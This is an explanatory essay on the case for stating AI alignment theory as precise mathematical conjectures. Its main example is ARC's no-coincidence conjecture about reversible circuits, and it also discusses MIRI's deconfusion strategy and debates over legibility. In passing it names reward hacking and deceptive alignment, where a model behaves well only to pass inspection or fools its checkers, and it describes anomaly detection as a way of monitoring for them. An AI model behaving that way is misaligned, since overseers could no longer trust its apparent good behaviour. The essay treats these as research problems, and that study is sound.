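# Stating alignment theory as precise conjectures: the arguments from legibility and cumulative progress

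## What a precise conjecture is, and what is claimed for it

AI alignment is the problem of ensuring that AI systems do what humans want. Alignment theory studies this problem with definitions, mathematical models and arguments, while other researchers in the field train systems and measure what they do. Much of what alignment theory studies does not exist yet. Geoffrey Irving is chief scientist of Resolution, a non-profit for alignment theory and experiment that launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. In an interview with 80,000 Hours (2026), he described how researchers might learn about an AI system far more capable than people before anyone builds one. They can study the strongest models available, design a small experiment around an obstacle expected to appear later, or write a mathematical model of the future system and reason about it on paper.

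Much of the reasoning on paper has so far been prose. Researchers write that a model deceives, or has a goal, or gives a good answer for a bad reason, and they rely on the ordinary meanings of these words, which soon prove inadequate. When an interviewer asked Irving whether a misbehaving model would be wicked in itself or only playing a role, he replied that he did not know what those words mean. He grants that alignment has its own concepts, such as reward hacking (earning a high score in training by means the designers did not intend), but he thinks they have gaps that atoms in physics and Nash equilibria in game theory do not. By his count, the field is at most 20 to 25 years old, and few people worked in it for most of that time. Some of the vagueness is older than the field, since philosophers have never reduced what people value to a short list of exact rules.

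Several alignment researchers want more of alignment theory to be stated as precise conjectures. A precise conjecture is an unproved statement whose terms are all defined, so that a proof or a counterexample would settle it. A familiar example is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A single exception would refute it, with no need to interpret what Goldbach meant.

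### An idea without a statement, and one with

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that seeks mechanistic explanations of neural network behaviour, has worked on ideas of both kinds. (It has no connection with the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks.)

Mechanistic anomaly detection means noticing when a model does well for the wrong reasons. If researchers understood the mechanism by which a model scores well in training, they could monitor the model on new inputs and raise an alarm whenever it scored well by some other mechanism, such as fooling whoever checks the answers. Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, thinks a working version would solve both reward hacking and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only to pass inspection. Yet he reports in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that "nobody has managed to turn it into a mathematically well-defined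 conjecture". He adds that he could not begin to say how the method would work, and suspects his colleagues could not either. Before anyone could try to refute the idea, someone would have to define what a mechanism is, when two mechanisms count as the same, and which mechanism produced the answer to a particular input.

ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture also began as an informal idea. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If the digit 3 made up 11% of the decimal digits of pi instead of 10%, mathematicians would expect an explanation, even if it fell short of a proof. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) formalizes a restricted version of this idea.

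The statement concerns reversible circuits. A circuit takes a string of bits (zeros and ones), passes them along wires through simple gates, and puts out another string. It is reversible if no gate ever sends two different inputs to the same output, so that the circuit as a whole merely shuffles the possible strings. Take a reversible circuit C on 3n bits, for some whole number n. C has the property P(C) if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there exists an algorithm V, the verifier, which receives a circuit C and a further string of bits, the advice string, which runs in polynomial time, and for which two things hold:

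- For every C with the property P(C), there is an advice string, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such advice string exists.

"Polynomial" means the running time, or the length, grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. ARC defines "random" in a footnote, remarking that the exact choice of definition probably matters little. The circuit has n² layers of n gates. Each gate has three inputs and three outputs, the wires connect to the gates at random, and each gate is chosen at random from the 40,320 reversible functions on three bits.

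### The case n = 5

With n = 5, the circuit has 15 wires and 125 gates, and it shuffles 2¹⁵ = 32,768 strings. Of these, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 end in five zeros. If the circuit shuffles like a random permutation, each of the 1,024 has a 1 in 32 chance of landing on a string that also ends in five zeros, so the expected number of hits is about 32. P(C) requires that there are no hits. The chance of that is about (1 − 1/32)¹⁰²⁴, or roughly e⁻³², which is one in 80 trillion. For general n, the chance is about e to the power −2ⁿ. This calculation assumes that random reversible circuits of sufficient depth behave like random permutations, which is itself only a conjecture.

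At n = 5, a chance of one in 80 trillion is not quite an outrageous coincidence, because there are far more than 80 trillion possible circuits of this size, and some of them should have the property by luck. The coincidence becomes outrageous as n grows, because each step up in n doubles the exponent, while the number of possible circuits grows much more slowly. At n = 20 the chance is about e to the power −1,000,000, and ARC's recipe allows at most about e to the power 160,000 circuits, so not even one should have the property by luck. Yet circuits with the property exist at every size. The simplest puts a NOT gate on every wire, which flips every bit. An input that ends in zeros then gives an output that ends in ones, and the reason is plain from the wiring. ARC's bet is that every circuit with the property has some such reason, perhaps a far less obvious one, and that a short string can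 point it out.

At n = 5, the verifier V could check the property by running all 1,024 inputs. At n = 100 there are 2²⁰⁰ inputs, a 61-digit number, which is too many to run. Sampling does not help, because an ordinary random circuit hits only about once in 2¹⁰⁰ tries, so on any feasible sample it looks exactly like a circuit with the property. V therefore has to examine how the circuit is put together, using the advice string to find where to look.

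V does not have to prove that a circuit has the property, though. The advice string only has to give evidence that the property would be unsurprising. Suppose a circuit for n = 5 leaves the first five wires alone and scrambles the other ten thoroughly. The end of the output then depends only on those ten bits, so only 32 different inputs matter. Each has a 1 in 32 chance of a hit, so the expected number of hits falls from 32 to one, and the circuit has the property with probability of about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept every circuit that has the property, so knowing that five wires are untouched ought to be enough for V to accept, even though most circuits of this kind lack the property.

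The 99% figure allows for this. ARC notes that if the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, an unresolved statement in complexity theory (the study of how much computation problems require). NP = coNP means, roughly, that if the "yes" answers to a type of question have short, checkable proofs, the "no" answers do too. Most specialists think it is false.

### The four claims

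The case for stating alignment theory as precise conjectures is spread across posts, talks and an interview by people at two organisations: Paul Christiano, Mike Winer and Eric Neyman at ARC, and Irving and Jacob Pfau at Resolution, who both used to work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Between them, they claim that precise conjectures let outsiders check the work and funders judge it, let results build on one another, and bring disputes to an end.

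The first claim is about legibility, meaning how well someone outside a research group can tell what the group claims and whether it has succeeded. Irving, who has pressed this claim hardest, told a conference in October 2025 that scientists take up well-posed problems, so the alignment field should state its problems concretely, in the language of the discipline it hopes to recruit. *Bringing more expertise to bear on alignment*, the write-up of the talk by Edmund Lau and colleagues, adds his condition that each formal version of a problem should come with an account of what it captures and misses. The no-coincidence conjecture fits the first half of this advice well, because a complexity theorist can read it and try to disprove it without holding any view about AI. UK AISI's alignment team listed it as an open problem in its May 2025 research agenda, and wrote that most of the questions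 raised by the team's own work were similarly modular, in that people could understand them without the full picture.

Irving also values checkability because a proof is right or wrong regardless of who wrote it, and he expects AI systems to be good at work with such a clear signal. He imagines researchers choosing definitions while AI systems generate candidate conjectures, prove some and find counterexamples to others, so the outsider who checks a result might be a program. Winer, however, says that not all of ARC's problems can be handed to outsiders yet. ARC can give many of its estimation problems to academics who each know one class of functions well, but he says its problems about real-world data still require too much background, even though he describes them as bounded technical questions.

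Pfau makes the claim about funding most directly. His talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* starts from a safety case, a structured argument that a given AI system is safe to use in a given setting. Such an argument rests on assumptions, such as that training has reached the behaviour the theory predicts. He wants to turn these assumptions into "crisp theoretical statements" or clean evaluations that many groups can attempt in parallel, and to fund as many attempts as possible. A funder can then pay for attempts at a stated target without having to guess which research programme has the deepest insight.

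Christiano's version of the argument is about detecting failure early. When he returned to the Alignment Research Center as executive director in 2026, he put the chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He defended the gamble partly by saying that ARC now pursues "a specific and falsifiable technical bet", so if the bet fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. He was writing chiefly for people who might work there. Donors also have an interest in learning early that a long shot has failed, but on this account ARC's own researchers would notice the failure, which doesn't mean that a donor could see it.

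Cumulativeness is how far later results build on earlier ones. The best testimony for it comes from inside ARC. Neyman wrote in *Competing with sampling* (2025) that conceptual and theoretical progress that year had been the fastest he had seen since he first came as an intern in 2022, and he mostly credited a more specific goal, beating random sampling at predicting a neural network's outputs. Winer describes a flywheel in which the new goal produced concrete technical problems, work on these clarified the larger philosophical picture, and the clearer picture led to further technical progress. The Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK institute, draws a parallel with information theory, which became far more tractable once entropy had an exact definition. The fund suspects that exact definitions of some intuitive concepts in AI security would help in the same way.

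Both reports from ARC are insiders' impressions of the pace of progress, and the statement they credit does not quite meet the definition of a precise conjecture. Neyman calls the principle behind the new goal a "semi-formalization". It promises a "mechanistic" estimate, and Winer concedes that ARC has no clear definition of that word. If the flywheel effect is real, a concrete but only partly formal goal was enough to start it.

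The last claim is that precision settles conceptual disputes, or at least makes it possible to settle them. ARC found that some researchers shared its intuition that surprising structure always has an explanation and others did not, and that the two sides had little to say to each other because it is hard to argue about whether such an informal statement is true. It wrote the conjecture partly to state its belief in a form that others could attack. In his conference talk, Irving described a larger dispute, about which of two possible worlds we are in. In one, alignment is a security problem against an adversary who exploits every gap, while in the other, training that comes close enough to good behaviour tends to settle into it. Nobody knows which is the case, and Lau and colleagues concede that the questions that might decide it may not yet be precise enough for any single answer to do so.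 They consider making those questions more precise to be valuable work in itself. Irving also wants the field to celebrate proofs that an approach cannot work as much as proofs that it can, as complexity theorists already do with their best-known negative results.

### Precise, true, relevant

Whether a statement is precise, whether it is true and whether it is relevant are separate questions, and the four claims are easy to overrate if these questions are confused. A conjecture is relevant if settling it would change what anyone should believe or do about frontier models, the most capable AI systems at a given time. Goldbach's conjecture is precise and most mathematicians believe it, but it has no bearing on frontier models. Mechanistic anomaly detection would matter a great deal if it worked, but it has not been stated precisely enough to be true or false.

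The no-coincidence conjecture is open and may stay open. It is precise, so a proof would settle it, but precision doesn't guarantee that a proof exists. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, and so can't be proved from them, because there may be no way to rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. ARC thinks a realistic goal is to find a particular verifier that very probably works.

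The conjecture is argued to be relevant to neural networks by analogy. A trained network also has a very surprising property: its errors on the training data are far smaller than those of a random network. ARC wants to know what structure inside the network accounts for this. If the conjecture proved false, ARC says it might lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction. But ARC cautions that the conjecture could be false through some accident of wording unrelated to explanations. It thinks it more likely that the conjecture is true for an equally unsatisfying reason, for instance because some verifier works with advice strings that do not describe the circuit's structure in any natural sense. Either result would settle the mathematics without answering the question about neural networks.

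Even a satisfying proof of the conjecture would address only part of ARC's plan. Christiano divides the plan into two bets: that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, and that finding the explanations for neural networks is tractable. He thinks the first is very likely and gives the second less than even odds. The conjecture belongs with the first because it concerns whether a suitable advice string exists for each circuit with the property, not how long it would take to find one.

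## Choosing what to make precise

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) formulated the no-coincidence conjecture in 2023, about two years before publishing it. ARC chose reversible circuits after trying graphs and two kinds of ordinary circuit and finding a fault in each. Readers can trace in its account of the discarded versions how an informal belief became a precise conjecture, and what the researchers gave up along the way.

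### From an intuition to a property of circuits

The intuition came from Gowers's *What makes mathematicians believe unproved mathematical statements* (2023). Gowers argued that when mathematicians call an unproved statement probable, they are judging how likely it is that there is a reason for it. He restricted his principle to sufficiently natural statements and offered criteria for judging how natural a statement is.

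ARC wanted a principle that would cover neural networks, but a statement about the weights of one particular network would hardly count as natural. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, says the hope is to replace mathematical taste with a measure of complexity. For example, ten bits are enough to pick out one of 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of coming true, about ten will come true by chance, and these need no further explanation. ARC counts a coincidence as outrageous only if chance should not produce even one case among all the candidates, as with the property P(C) for large n.

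This gives a definite threshold, but it drops the restriction that made Gowers's principle easier to believe. A commenter on ARC's post objected that most true statements about simple programs have no explanation shorter than running the program, and that mathematicians rarely notice this because they choose beautiful problems. Hilton replied that a reason need not be a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians understand roughly why, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. The commenter was not persuaded, and expected any system of heuristic arguments to have blind spots, as systems of proof do.

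ARC's first setting was triangles in random graphs. The graph has three groups of n dots, and a line joins any two dots in different groups with a probability of about 1/√n. For n = 10,000, the probability is 1%, and the graph has about three million lines and a million triangles, give or take a few thousand. ARC treated a count somewhat above n to the power 1.75 as an outrageous coincidence. For n = 10,000, that is ten million triangles, which is thousands of standard deviations above the average. The verifier had to finish in time proportional to the number of lines, because with more time it could count the triangles.

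The no-coincidence principle turned out to be true for triangles, but for a reason Hilton calls relatively uninteresting. If a graph has ten million triangles, then by the pigeonhole principle at least one of the 10,000 dots in the first group belongs to a thousand or more of them, while a typical dot belongs to about a hundred. The advice string specifies that dot, and the verifier counts its triangles in a single pass through the list of lines. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to other polygons and to permanents, which are numbers calculated from a square table that are extremely hard to compute exactly. ARC concluded that these settings were still not rich enough and moved on to circuits, which can express a great deal of mathematics.

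The Alignment Research Center began with circuits that take n bits and return one bit. The outrageous coincidence was that the circuit returns 1 on every input. This version had two faults. First, a verifier could test it by sampling, without an advice string. A random function would return 1 on fifty random inputs only about once in 2⁵⁰ tries, so fifty 1s in a row are enough evidence. Second, under some of the most natural definitions of a random circuit, most random circuits always return 0 or always return 1, so a circuit that always returns 1 is not a coincidence. This happens because ordinary gates merge inputs. An AND gate, for instance, returns 0 for three of the four pairs of bits it can receive. Once two inputs to the circuit produce the same values on a whole layer of wires, they also produce the same values on every later layer. In a deep circuit, this merging can go on until every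 input gives the same output.

To rule out sampling, ARC next gave the circuit 2n input bits and n output bits, and required that it never output n zeros. As in the final version, the forbidden output is too rare for sampling to find. But the gates still mapped different inputs to the same output.

Reversible gates avoid this problem, so ARC chose them. But a reversible circuit produces every possible string exactly once, so some input always produces the string of zeros. The final property therefore fixes n of the 3n input bits at zero and checks only n of the output bits. That leaves 2n free input bits and n output bits to check, the same proportions as before.

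Each change repaired a definite fault but took the statement further from anything people would care about for its own sake. Gowers could use the digits of pi as an example, whereas the property P(C) is of interest only as an example of something very unlikely. A typical circuit in the conjecture also discards no information, while neural networks discard a great deal. One commenter suggested stating the conjecture directly about transformers, the networks behind language models, with unusually good prediction of text as the coincidence.

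### Trying to break the statement

A commenter on ARC's post found that the exact distribution of random circuits can matter a great deal, although ARC had said it probably matters little if the circuits are deep enough. The Toffoli gate, a standard reversible gate, flips one bit if two others are both 1, so it leaves a string of zeros unchanged. A circuit made only of Toffoli gates therefore turns all zeros into all zeros. No such circuit has the property, so a verifier that rejects everything satisfies the conjecture for these circuits. ARC's own distribution avoids this problem because it draws on every reversible gate with three inputs.

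Other readers asked why the figure was 99%. ARC admitted that it was a "kind-of lazy" choice. As the figure approaches 100%, the verifier is allowed to wrongly accept fewer circuits, so its checks have to be more thorough. At 99%, it can start by counting the gates of each type and accept any circuit with unusual proportions, since these might be a sign of relevant structure. ARC suspects that the conjecture would still hold if the exceptions were an exponentially small fraction of circuits instead of 1%, and that the advice string needs to be only slightly longer than a description of the circuit. It chose to publish a weaker version, but many theoretical computer scientists think even that is false. A reader's post, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, uses an extra assumption to derive stronger versions from the published one, though Hilton does not see why the assumption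 should hold.

One reader noticed that nobody can refute the conjecture just by exhibiting circuits. A counterexample would have to be an infinite family of circuits, all with the property, whose advice strings grow too fast. Showing that every member has the property would require a proof, but that proof would have a fixed length and, with small changes, could serve as the advice string for each circuit. Neyman replied that someone might still refute the conjecture by proving that every verifier misses some circuit, without being able to say which. ARC already suspects that the conjecture has no proof, so there are fewer ways to settle it than a reader might expect from its wording.

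Neyman also reports that when ARC randomly generated small reversible circuits with the property, the structure responsible was obvious. This is mild support at best, because structure is easiest to see in small circuits, and ARC still relies on its original intuition for large ones.

### An undefined word at the centre

ARC defines every term in the no-coincidence conjecture, but much of its current work rests on a principle with one term left undefined. The matching sampling principle (MSP) holds that for any architecture and any degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that architecture. Winer concedes that "mechanistic" is undefined. This is a serious gap because without that word the principle is trivial, since sampling itself would count as the estimator.

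ARC usually describes a mechanistic method as one that never assumes that unseen behaviour looks like the behaviour already seen. Winer illustrates this with the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Say someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, for a total of 40. A sampler assumes that the remaining numbers look the same, and estimates 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimator might presume that the two kinds balance, and that one number's score is no guide to another's. The total of 40 then counts only for the numbers checked, and the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

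Nobody has proved that the scores are independent in this way. ARC claims that if they aren't, some argument reveals the dependence, and the estimator could take that argument as advice.

The gloss has a problem when the inputs come from the real world, because no one can work out from first principles how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework. ARC is therefore willing to learn about the data from samples, as long as it treats the model mechanistically. Winer's reason for treating the two differently is that training has shaped the model to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, while nothing has shaped nature that way. This distinction is sensible, but it does not follow from the gloss, which is supposed to apply to "any object". It seems to follow from an unstated idea about which parts of the world might be adversaries. Winer also describes a mechanistic method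 as one that breaks a frightening object into pieces that cannot conspire, but he suspects that this is a much weaker property.

ARC can still prove exact results about particular estimators without settling what "mechanistic" means. For example, it can compare the error and running time of its algorithm for multilayer perceptrons, which are simple layered neural networks, with those of sampling. But a critic would need the definition to refute the general principle. Even if every known method did worse than sampling on some architecture, the critic would still have to show that no mechanistic method could do better.

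Resolution's founders suggested at its launch that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. In their view, it takes judgement that people develop through long experience and close mentorship, and the best human researchers still had more of this judgement than AI systems did. If they are right, Irving's division of labour, in which people choose the definitions and AI systems generate and prove the conjectures, leaves the hardest work to people.

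### The case for waiting

A group of researchers may be too confused about a subject for any definition to help. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment theory groups, built its strategy around this possibility. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) described MIRI's aim as "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. He gives the example of being puzzled, at ten, about what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation. He says the best mathematicians of 1700 were puzzled by this too. At twenty he no longer was, because he had learned concepts that mathematicians had worked out since 1700.

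Soares thinks that formal statements often arrive late. Michael Faraday had largely correct intuitions about electromagnetism, but could convey them only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday and put the same understanding into a few equations. Soares compares MIRI's own research to Faraday's journal, and concludes that Faraday didn't need to promote the journal before somebody distilled it. He also believes that researchers have to clear up some confusions before they can reach others. So MIRI decided to keep most of its results private to give itself time to think, and accepted that donors would find its work harder to judge.

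Soares's discussion of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, shows what he feared from stating things too soon. People feel that AlphaGo could not take over the world, however much computing power it had, because it does not reason about the real world. Soares considers two definitions of reasoning about the real world. It might mean that the possibilities a system considers literally include reality, but ancient people reasoned well about the world without knowing that equations describe the universe. Or it might mean that the system builds small models of the whole of reality, but he cannot say why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits should count as such a model when a chessboard does not. Anyone who had insisted on a definition at this point would have had to choose between candidates that Soares already knew were inadequate.

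In *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion* (2021), Adam Shimi warned that researchers who formalize an idea can come to prefer an inaccurate formal version to the informal idea, and then forget the informal idea. They can also judge attempts at deconfusion by the standards of mathematics, which do not suit that work. Shimi was addressing people with a background like his own, in mathematics or theoretical computer science, and conceded that others may need the opposite advice.

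The reply is that researchers find their confusions by trying to state a conjecture, and MIRI's own post supports this. Soares writes there that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle", and he cites logical induction as an example of progress. This is MIRI's theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. He values it mainly as a sign that the researchers had become less confused, but says that writing the paper reduced their confusion further. Winer similarly says that work on technical problems in the MSP clarified the philosophical ones.

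ARC's discarded circuits are a more specific example. ARC had assumed that a circuit that always returns 1 is an extreme coincidence, and learned otherwise only when it had to define a random circuit. People could have discussed this in prose for a long time without noticing that "surprising" has no meaning until someone specifies what is ordinary.

This reply is strongest where there are clear cases to check a definition against. ARC could test a candidate property on random circuits and see that it failed. Soares had no such test for "reasoning about the real world", because the examples were themselves disputed. "Mechanistic" is an intermediate case. ARC is sure about some examples, and trying to use the word has exposed the puzzle about real data, but work on the MSP has not yet produced a definition.

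### The pull of what can be stated

A field that rewards exact statements may neglect problems it cannot yet state precisely, even if each of its formalisations is sound. ARC's agenda partly fits this description. Of the five ingredients Winer lists in the plan for aligning a powerful AI system, the estimators have advanced furthest, and each new kind of network gives researchers another clear problem to work on. He calls the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of the agenda. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which no one at ARC can state precisely, is mostly set aside for now.

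The neglect may also have an innocent explanation, since both of these parts depend on tools that ARC has not finished building. Winer says ARC won't be able to test ideas about what to align to for years. Neglect can also be temporary. Until recently ARC did not know how to approach real-world data, but within a few months the problem had become a list of bounded technical questions that ARC hasn't got round to.

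Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025) raises a related worry. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and so are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or allow others to, while the problem looks unsolved. Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve the problems that leaders do not understand. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value for reducing existential risk. He would prefer people to work on illegible problems, above all by making them legible.

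Dai's sense of "legible" has little to do with mathematical precision. Any policymaker can understand that a chatbot should not help terrorists build biological weapons, although nobody has defined "help" exactly. The no-coincidence conjecture is exact in every term but obscure to almost everyone in government. A proof of it would be unlikely to speed up the release of any model. Dai's argument would apply to a precise conjecture only if leaders took its proof as reassurance, which could happen if the conjecture supported a safety case.

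His essay is still relevant to the selection worry, because he observes that problems obscure to leaders are more likely to be obscure to researchers and funders too, and so to be neglected. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, the list he published after readers asked for examples, includes the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy. It is hard to imagine either as a precise conjecture, so a field that accepted only such conjectures would drop both.

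Some of the replies to Dai also apply to precision. One commenter on *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* suspected that many neglected problems are neglected for good reason, and raised the possibility, without endorsing it, that legibility correlates with importance. The same commenter doubted that leaders would stop for a problem they understood, and pointed out that the Pentagon had announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler. Dai answered a similar objection by narrowing his claim to problems that would in fact delay deployment. Another commenter argued that a problem is usually easier to solve once people can see it clearly, because they can run experiments on it. Problems that researchers can state exactly are also usually easier to solve, so some drift towards them is sensible.

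Dai himself raises the objection that matters most for ARC, crediting Christiano, which is that people may need to solve a more legible problem before they can solve a less legible one. On this view, training models on people's ratings of their answers (RLHF) was worthwhile because the experience would help with the harder problem of aligning much stronger systems. One commenter argued instead that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse, and gave RLHF as the central case. By concentrating on estimators, ARC is also betting that solving a more legible problem will help with less legible ones. If the estimators succeed but anomaly detection still has no exact statement some years later, the selection worry will look justified.

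### Signs that a statement came too early

One sign that a statement was made precise too early is that someone settles it without learning much about the idea behind it, as happened with the triangle version. Hilton still recommends the proof as an exercise for people learning ARC's definitions, but finding a dot with too many triangles teaches little about why surprising facts have explanations. ARC acknowledges that its present conjecture could also be settled without teaching much about that idea.

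It is also a bad sign if the answer changes with a detail that the authors thought unimportant. This happened with the choice of gates and, in the version where the circuit always returns 1, with the distribution of random circuits. In both cases the problem was what counted as ordinary, which suggests checking that first in other conjectures about surprise.

A researcher's response to a failure is harder to interpret. ARC says that it is not committed to its formulation and would want to revise the conjecture if some clever form of sampling made it trivial. But researchers who can always revise the statement never have to give up the idea behind it. ARC has reduced this danger by naming in advance some conditions under which it would abandon the conjecture. For example, Hilton says ARC would have to do so if a sizeable fraction of random circuits had the property, because the property would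 then no longer be an outrageous coincidence.

The clearest admission of making something precise too early concerns ARC's older work on heuristic explanations, its attempt to define a good explanation of a network's behaviour. Hilton ranks the possible requirements from loose to specific, starting with the requirement that an explanation be mathematical rather than a story people find convincing, and ending with a detailed list of conditions that ARC's researchers found intuitively appealing. He is comfortable defending the loose requirement, but thinks the detailed list is probably too specific and that ARC spent too much effort on it. He now advises against getting attached to any condition that ARC cannot tie to a specific application, and suggests looking for concrete cases that will either change the researchers' minds or make their intuitions more convincing to others.

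## Letting outsiders check progress

In 2025, alignment researchers published two conjectures and invited the public to work on them. ARC published its no-coincidence conjecture early in the year. In April, John Wentworth and David Lorell offered $500 for a proof of a conjecture about what they call natural latents. Readers' responses to the two conjectures are a fair test of the claim that precise statements let outsiders check progress.

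### What readers did with ARC's conjecture

One early contribution came from a reader who asked whether ARC's 99% referred to all random reversible circuits or only to those without the property P(C). Hilton replied that the two readings agree if the share of circuits with the property tends to zero, and that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if the share didn't tend to zero.

An outsider can investigate that condition without knowing ARC's plans. It is also much easier to meet than the assumption that random circuits behave like random permutations. Suppose only that a circuit's outputs on any two inputs are independent. The number of hits then averages 2ⁿ, with a standard deviation of about the square root of 2ⁿ. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most about one circuit in 2ⁿ can have no hits, or about one in a million for n = 20. John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural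 Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, cite a theorem by Gay, He, Kocurek and O'Donnell that the outputs of random reversible circuits are nearly independent, and conclude from it that the property is rare.

In *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, posted in March 2025, Glauber De Bona assumes that a verifier V exists and wrongly accepts at most 1% of the circuits that lack the property. These wrongly accepted circuits are called false alarms here. Every false alarm has a short proof that it is one, consisting of the advice string that V accepts and an input that hits. Deciding whether a circuit lacks the property is NP-complete, so any question whose "yes" answers have short, checkable proofs can be translated into it. An efficient translation therefore turns each circuit C into another circuit f(C), which lacks the property exactly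 when C is a false alarm.

De Bona's improved verifier runs V on both C and f(C) and accepts C only if V accepts both. If C has the property, it is not a false alarm, so f(C) has the property too and V can accept both. If C is a false alarm, f(C) lacks the property, and V may well reject f(C).

Quantifying "may well" requires the extra assumption that some translation makes V reject f(C) for at least a fixed fraction of the false alarms. If that fraction is a half, each round halves the false alarms, and seven rounds reduce a 1% rate to less than 0.01%. But the rounds also increase the running time. If the translation can square the size of the circuit, each round can double the exponent, so a verifier that took n² steps might take n²⁵⁶ after seven rounds, which is still polynomial but useless in practice.

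De Bona himself pointed out that the argument could fail if the translation preserves the suspicious structure in the circuit that makes V accept a false alarm, because V would then accept f(C) as well. He suggested translating through another standard problem, which would probably remove that structure. An ARC researcher noticed that a stronger form of the assumption, with efficient enough translations, would give a verifier that never errs. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP, and the researcher doubted that anyone could show this so easily.

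The participants in this exchange did not need a view about AI, as Irving had hoped. But a conditional theorem about stronger versions does not settle whether the conjecture is true. De Bona is inclined to think it false, and he noted how hard that would be to prove. If NP = coNP, the property has short, checkable proofs and the conjecture holds. A refutation would therefore show that NP and coNP differ, and hence that P ≠ NP, which no one has proved. ARC also doubts that the conjecture can be proved, so outsiders have little reason to expect a solution to check, and the conjecture is a poor measure of ARC's progress.

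### From circuits to networks

Dunbar and Aaronson, at the University of Texas at Austin, tried to bring the conjecture closer to neural networks. They had to deal with many random networks merging different inputs, much as ARC's ordinary circuits did.

They follow the correlation k between a very wide network's responses to two different inputs. Under their settings, the correlation one layer later depends only on k and on the activation function, the fixed nonlinear function that each neuron applies. It is

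C(k) = (a₀² + a₁²k + 2a₂²k² + 6a₃²k³ + …) / S,

where a₀ is the function's average over inputs drawn from a bell curve, the other coefficients describe its shape, and S is the average of its square. If k is zero, only a₀² is left on top, so uncorrelated responses stay uncorrelated only if the average is zero. The theorem is that the outputs of a deep network become nearly independent exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and has zero average.

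The function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a positive average. Two inputs with a correlation of 0.5 have a correlation of 0.61 after one ReLU layer and 0.68 after two, and the correlation keeps rising towards 1 with more layers. After enough layers, the network responds to almost everything in the same way. Subtracting about 0.4 from ReLU makes its average zero. The correlation then falls from 0.5 to 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two, and keeps falling towards zero. The S-shaped function tanh already has an average of zero.

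Dunbar and Aaronson acknowledge several limits to their result. It relies on an approximation that ignores small effects of finite width, and the width may have to grow exponentially with the depth. For networks of polynomial size, they get only polynomially small dependence between outputs, whereas for reversible circuits the dependence is exponentially small. The networks are also untrained, while ARC cares about trained ones.

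They then state a no-coincidence conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The rare property is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs of 1s and −1s gives an output with all n numbers negative. They are agnostic about whether the conjecture is true, but offer it as the "correct" analogue of ARC's.

However, the property as printed does not seem to be rare. Each output number is negative half the time, so each input has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving an all-negative output. With 2ⁿ inputs, the expected number of all-negative outputs is one, and if the outputs behave as if independent, about 37% of random networks have none. (Opposite inputs to a tanh network give opposite outputs, but this doesn't change the figure.) No verifier can accept that 37% and also reject 99% of all random networks, so the printed conjecture would be false for a reason that has nothing to do with explanations. ARC's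 version avoids this by having twice as many free input bits as output bits to check. Checking only half of the network's outputs would probably fix the new version too.

The slip does not affect the theorem, and anyone who can count hits can find it, which is a point in favor of precision. But it also means that a statement can define all its terms and still differ from what its authors meant.

### The $500 conjecture

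Wentworth and Lorell study when different observers of the same world would summarise it with the same concepts. One of their examples is a die with an unknown bias (Λ), rolled 500 times (X₁) and then another 500 times (X₂). Someone who already knows the bias can't predict the second batch any better by seeing the first. Either batch alone also gives nearly as much information about the bias as both together.

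A variable like this is a stochastic natural latent. Write I(A;B|C) for the information that A gives about B once C is known, and H(A|B) for the uncertainty left in A once B is known. Then Λ is a stochastic natural latent with error ε if

- I(X₁;X₂|Λ) ≤ ε,
- I(Λ;X₁|X₂) ≤ ε, and
- I(Λ;X₂|X₁) ≤ ε.

For a deterministic natural latent, the last two conditions become H(Λ|X₁) ≤ ε and H(Λ|X₂) ≤ ε, so either batch alone nearly determines the value of Λ. The exact bias of the die fails this test because its later decimal places remain uncertain after 500 rolls, though a rounded value might pass.

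The conjecture was that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists with error ε, a deterministic one exists with error at most Cε, where C is the same constant for every distribution. Wentworth and Lorell said that a C of 2 or 3 would be good enough. They wanted the result because deterministic latents are simpler to work with, and a proof would show that little is lost by using only them.

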